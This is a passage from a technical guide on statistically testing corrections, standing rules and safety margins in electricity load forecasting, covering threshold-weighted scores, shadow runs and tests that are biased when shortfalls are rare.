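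If corrections help only in some conditions, an average over all days can hide the benefit. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) describes a more general test by Giacomini and White, which can use information available beforehand to predict which forecast will do better. An analyst could regress the daily gain from correction on the forecast temperature. A clear positive slope would mean that corrections help more on days forecast to be hot.

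### When the measured load is the wrong yardstick

A statistically significant result can still be misleading if the test uses the wrong load figures. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, described earlier, the automatic correction improved Italy's forecast on early load figures but harmed it on settled ones. Both results were significant in a Diebold–Mariano test in each of five runs.

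The control room should decide in advance which load figures it will use to judge corrections. Early figures are good enough for daily feedback, but a decision to keep or stop a type of correction can usually wait for the settled figures.

A correction can also change the load being forecast. Suppose the base forecast is 21,000 MW and an operator raises it to 22,500 MW. The higher forecast triggers a public appeal to save power, and customers cut their use by 900 MW.

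| | Load (MW) | Base error (MW) | Final error (MW) | Value added in one hour (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the appeal | 21,500 | +500 | −1,000 | −500 |
| Without the appeal | 22,400 | +1,400 | −100 | +1,300 |

In the log, the correction appears to have made the forecast 500 MW worse, but the corrected forecast was nearly perfect as a forecast of what customers would otherwise have used. Adding back the estimated cut in use, as ERCOT did after Winter Storm Fern, fixes this only if the estimate is good. If customers cut their use by 300 MW and the analyst adds back 900 MW, the test will still be wrong. It is safest to mark such hours in the log and report them separately, with and without the adjustment.

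The distortion can also make a correction look more accurate than it was. When the forecast is higher, the grid operator gets more power plants ready, which may keep real-time prices low, so a cryptocurrency miner that would have shut down keeps running. The load is then higher than it would have been, and closer to the raised forecast.

Most corrections have little or no effect on the load, so the base forecast's error shows how large the error would have been without them. For public appeals, which can change the load, comparing customers who received an appeal with customers who didn't is more reliable than any adjustment afterwards, especially if the operator chooses the two groups at random.

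### Giving high loads more weight

Errors at high load matter most, but scoring only the hours with the highest load rewards exaggerated forecasts, as the forecaster's dilemma shows. A threshold-weighted score avoids this by also penalising false alarms. For absolute error, the analyst chooses a threshold θ, raises every load and every forecast below θ up to θ, and then takes the difference:

score = |max(L, θ) − max(F, θ)|.

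If the load and the forecast are both below θ, the score is zero. If only the forecast is above θ, the score still penalizes the part above θ.

Suppose that on three days with the same weather, the load is 34,500, 35,500 and 36,500 MW. The best forecast for all three days is 35,500 MW, and a more cautious forecaster says 36,500 MW. With θ at 35,000 MW, the scores are:

| Load (MW) | Score for a forecast of 35,500 MW | Score for a forecast of 36,500 MW |
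|---|---|---|
| 34,500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 35,500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 36,500 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 2,500 |

Someone who looked only at the day with the highest load would prefer 36,500 MW. The threshold-weighted score correctly favours 35,500 MW.

Squaring these differences doesn't give a sound score for a forecast of average load. If the load is equally likely to be 34,000 or 36,000 MW, the average is 35,000 MW, but raising the lower load to θ moves the best-scoring forecast up to 35,500 MW. A sound version for squared error is

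score = max(0, L − θ)² − max(0, F − θ)² − 2 × max(0, F − θ) × (L − F).

When the load and the forecast are both above θ, this is the ordinary squared error. When both are below θ, it is zero.

Another option is to weight each hour by something known beforehand. The hot-weather weights that users can set for training in *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* could also be used in a test, as long as they depend on the forecast temperature or the base forecast and not on the load that followed.

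Neither method adds evidence. If only eight days a year reach the threshold, the result is based on roughly eight days, and the analyst should report that number beside the score.

### Testing a standing rule before and after it goes live

A standing rule is easier to test than a person's corrections, because an analyst can work out what the rule would have done in the past. Suppose the rule raises the load forecast by a fixed percentage when the forecast temperature is above a threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold and the percentage using data from 2023 and 2024, fixes them, and then calculates the forecast value added for 2025. If the result is disappointing and the analyst changes the percentage, 2025 becomes part of the tuning data. As Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out, the revised rule then needs a new test period.

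A fair test on past data uses only the information forecasters had at the time. Kazemzadeh and Naderi make no claims about their prototype's accuracy because an input that summarised recent sales included sales from the day being forecast. An analyst testing a rule for correcting load forecasts would make a similar mistake by using measured rather than forecast temperatures, or base forecasts from a model later trained on the test year.

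The next step is to run the rule in shadow. Every day, software applies it to the live base forecast and stores the result, but nobody sees or uses it. Forecasters who saw it might move their own figures towards it, which would make comparing the two unfair. A shadow run can reveal practical faults that a test on tidy past data misses, such as a weather feed that arrives after the forecast is due.

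A shadow run is unlikely to prove that a rule for rare events works. Suppose a rule for hot days improves the forecast by an average of 300 MWh on the days it applies, with a standard deviation of 600 MWh. An ordinary test needs about 31 such days to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, which takes about four years if there are eight hot days a year. The shadow run should still last through at least one season in which the rule applies, but the decision must rest mainly on past data and on whether there is a convincing reason for the rule to work.

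Checking the results every week and stopping as soon as they look significant makes a false success much more likely. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) gives a method that stays valid however often someone checks. It requires a limit, set before each outcome, on how far apart the two forecasts' scores could be. This limit is easy to set for absolute error, because a 300 MW correction can't change the error in any hour by more than 300 MW. In Coelho's simulations, however, the method needed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many cases as a test with a fixed end date and a known variance.

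A rule that passes should go live with an expiry date and switch off automatically on that date unless someone renews it. The date should depend on the reason for the rule. A correction for a closed factory should end on the day the factory reopens, and a hot-weather rule at the end of the summer. Any rule should also end when engineers retrain the model or change the weather supplier, because either change can remove the fault the rule was correcting.

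Renewing a correction rule should require a new test on the current model. The software can keep calculating an expired rule's corrections without applying them, so the evidence will be ready if the fault returns. A useful rule might expire just before a heat wave, but a warning a few weeks before the expiry date is a safer way to handle that risk than leaving every old rule in force.

### Testing a margin

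A control room that adds a safety margin deliberately makes the forecast less accurate, so forecast value added is the wrong test for the margin. The control room should instead measure coverage, cost and the shortages that the margin prevented.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the load plus any missing supply was no more than staff had prepared for. If staff aim for the 80th percentile, they should fall short on about 20 evenings in 100, but anything from 12 to 28 is consistent with that aim if the evenings are independent. The analyst also has to count the same quantity that staff were trying to cover, and the two did not match for California's percentile settings.

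Rare shortfalls are much harder to check. With a margin set at the 97.5th percentile, 100 evenings would have 2.5 shortfalls on average, and there is an 8% chance of seeing none. A season without a shortfall therefore doesn't show that the margin is too large.

For cost, the analyst can use the two prices from the earlier formula: α for each megawatt of surplus and β for each megawatt of shortage. If f is the figure that staff prepared for and N is the actual need, the cost is

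α × max(0, f − N) + β × max(0, N − f).

The best margin is the one with the lowest average cost, but a paired test of these costs can strongly favor the wrong margin when shortfalls are rare. In the earlier table, the best margin was 1,960 MW when a shortage cost 39 times as much as a surplus. On most evenings, this margin costs exactly 460 units more than a margin of 1,500 MW, but it saves 17,940 units on an evening when the need exceeds both. There is a 13% chance that the need will not exceed 1,500 MW on any of 30 independent evenings. The smaller margin would then cost 460 units less every time, and the test would show overwhelming evidence for the wrong choice.

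Coelho shows that this is a general fault of the Diebold–Mariano test for extreme forecasts. When shortfalls are scarce, the test tends to favour the less cautious forecast, whichever is better. In simulations, it wrongly favoured the less cautious forecast at more than twice the intended rate whenever the expected number of shortfalls was below 25. The test had the same problem with real forecasts of losses on seven stock indices. Among significant results from 250-day periods, 18.4% of those favouring the less cautious model contradicted the ranking based on all other days, compared with 6.9% of those favouring the more cautious one.

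At the 97.5th percentile, it takes about 1,000 evenings, or nearly three years, to observe 25 shortfalls. Until then, the analyst should report the number of shortfalls beside the average cost. Coelho found that a bootstrap version of the test removed most of the bias in simulations. This version resamples the observed cases to see how much the statistic varies, but it is not guaranteed to work in small samples.

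To count the shortages avoided, the analyst has to work out what would have happened without the margin. Suppose the base forecast is 20,000 MW, the reserve is 800 MW and the margin is another 1,000 MW. The system turns out to need 21,500 MW. Without the margin, staff would have prepared 700 MW too little. But if plants that can start in ten minutes could have supplied 500 MW, the margin prevented a shortage of only 200 MW.

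The analyst can then compare the cost of the margin with the shortage it prevented. If the margin costs $20,000 an evening for 100 evenings and prevents 1,000 MWh of shortage, each megawatt-hour avoided costs $2,000. That is worth paying if the alternative was to disconnect customers who would lose $10,000 per megawatt-hour, but not if a neighbouring system would have sold the power for $500 per megawatt-hour.
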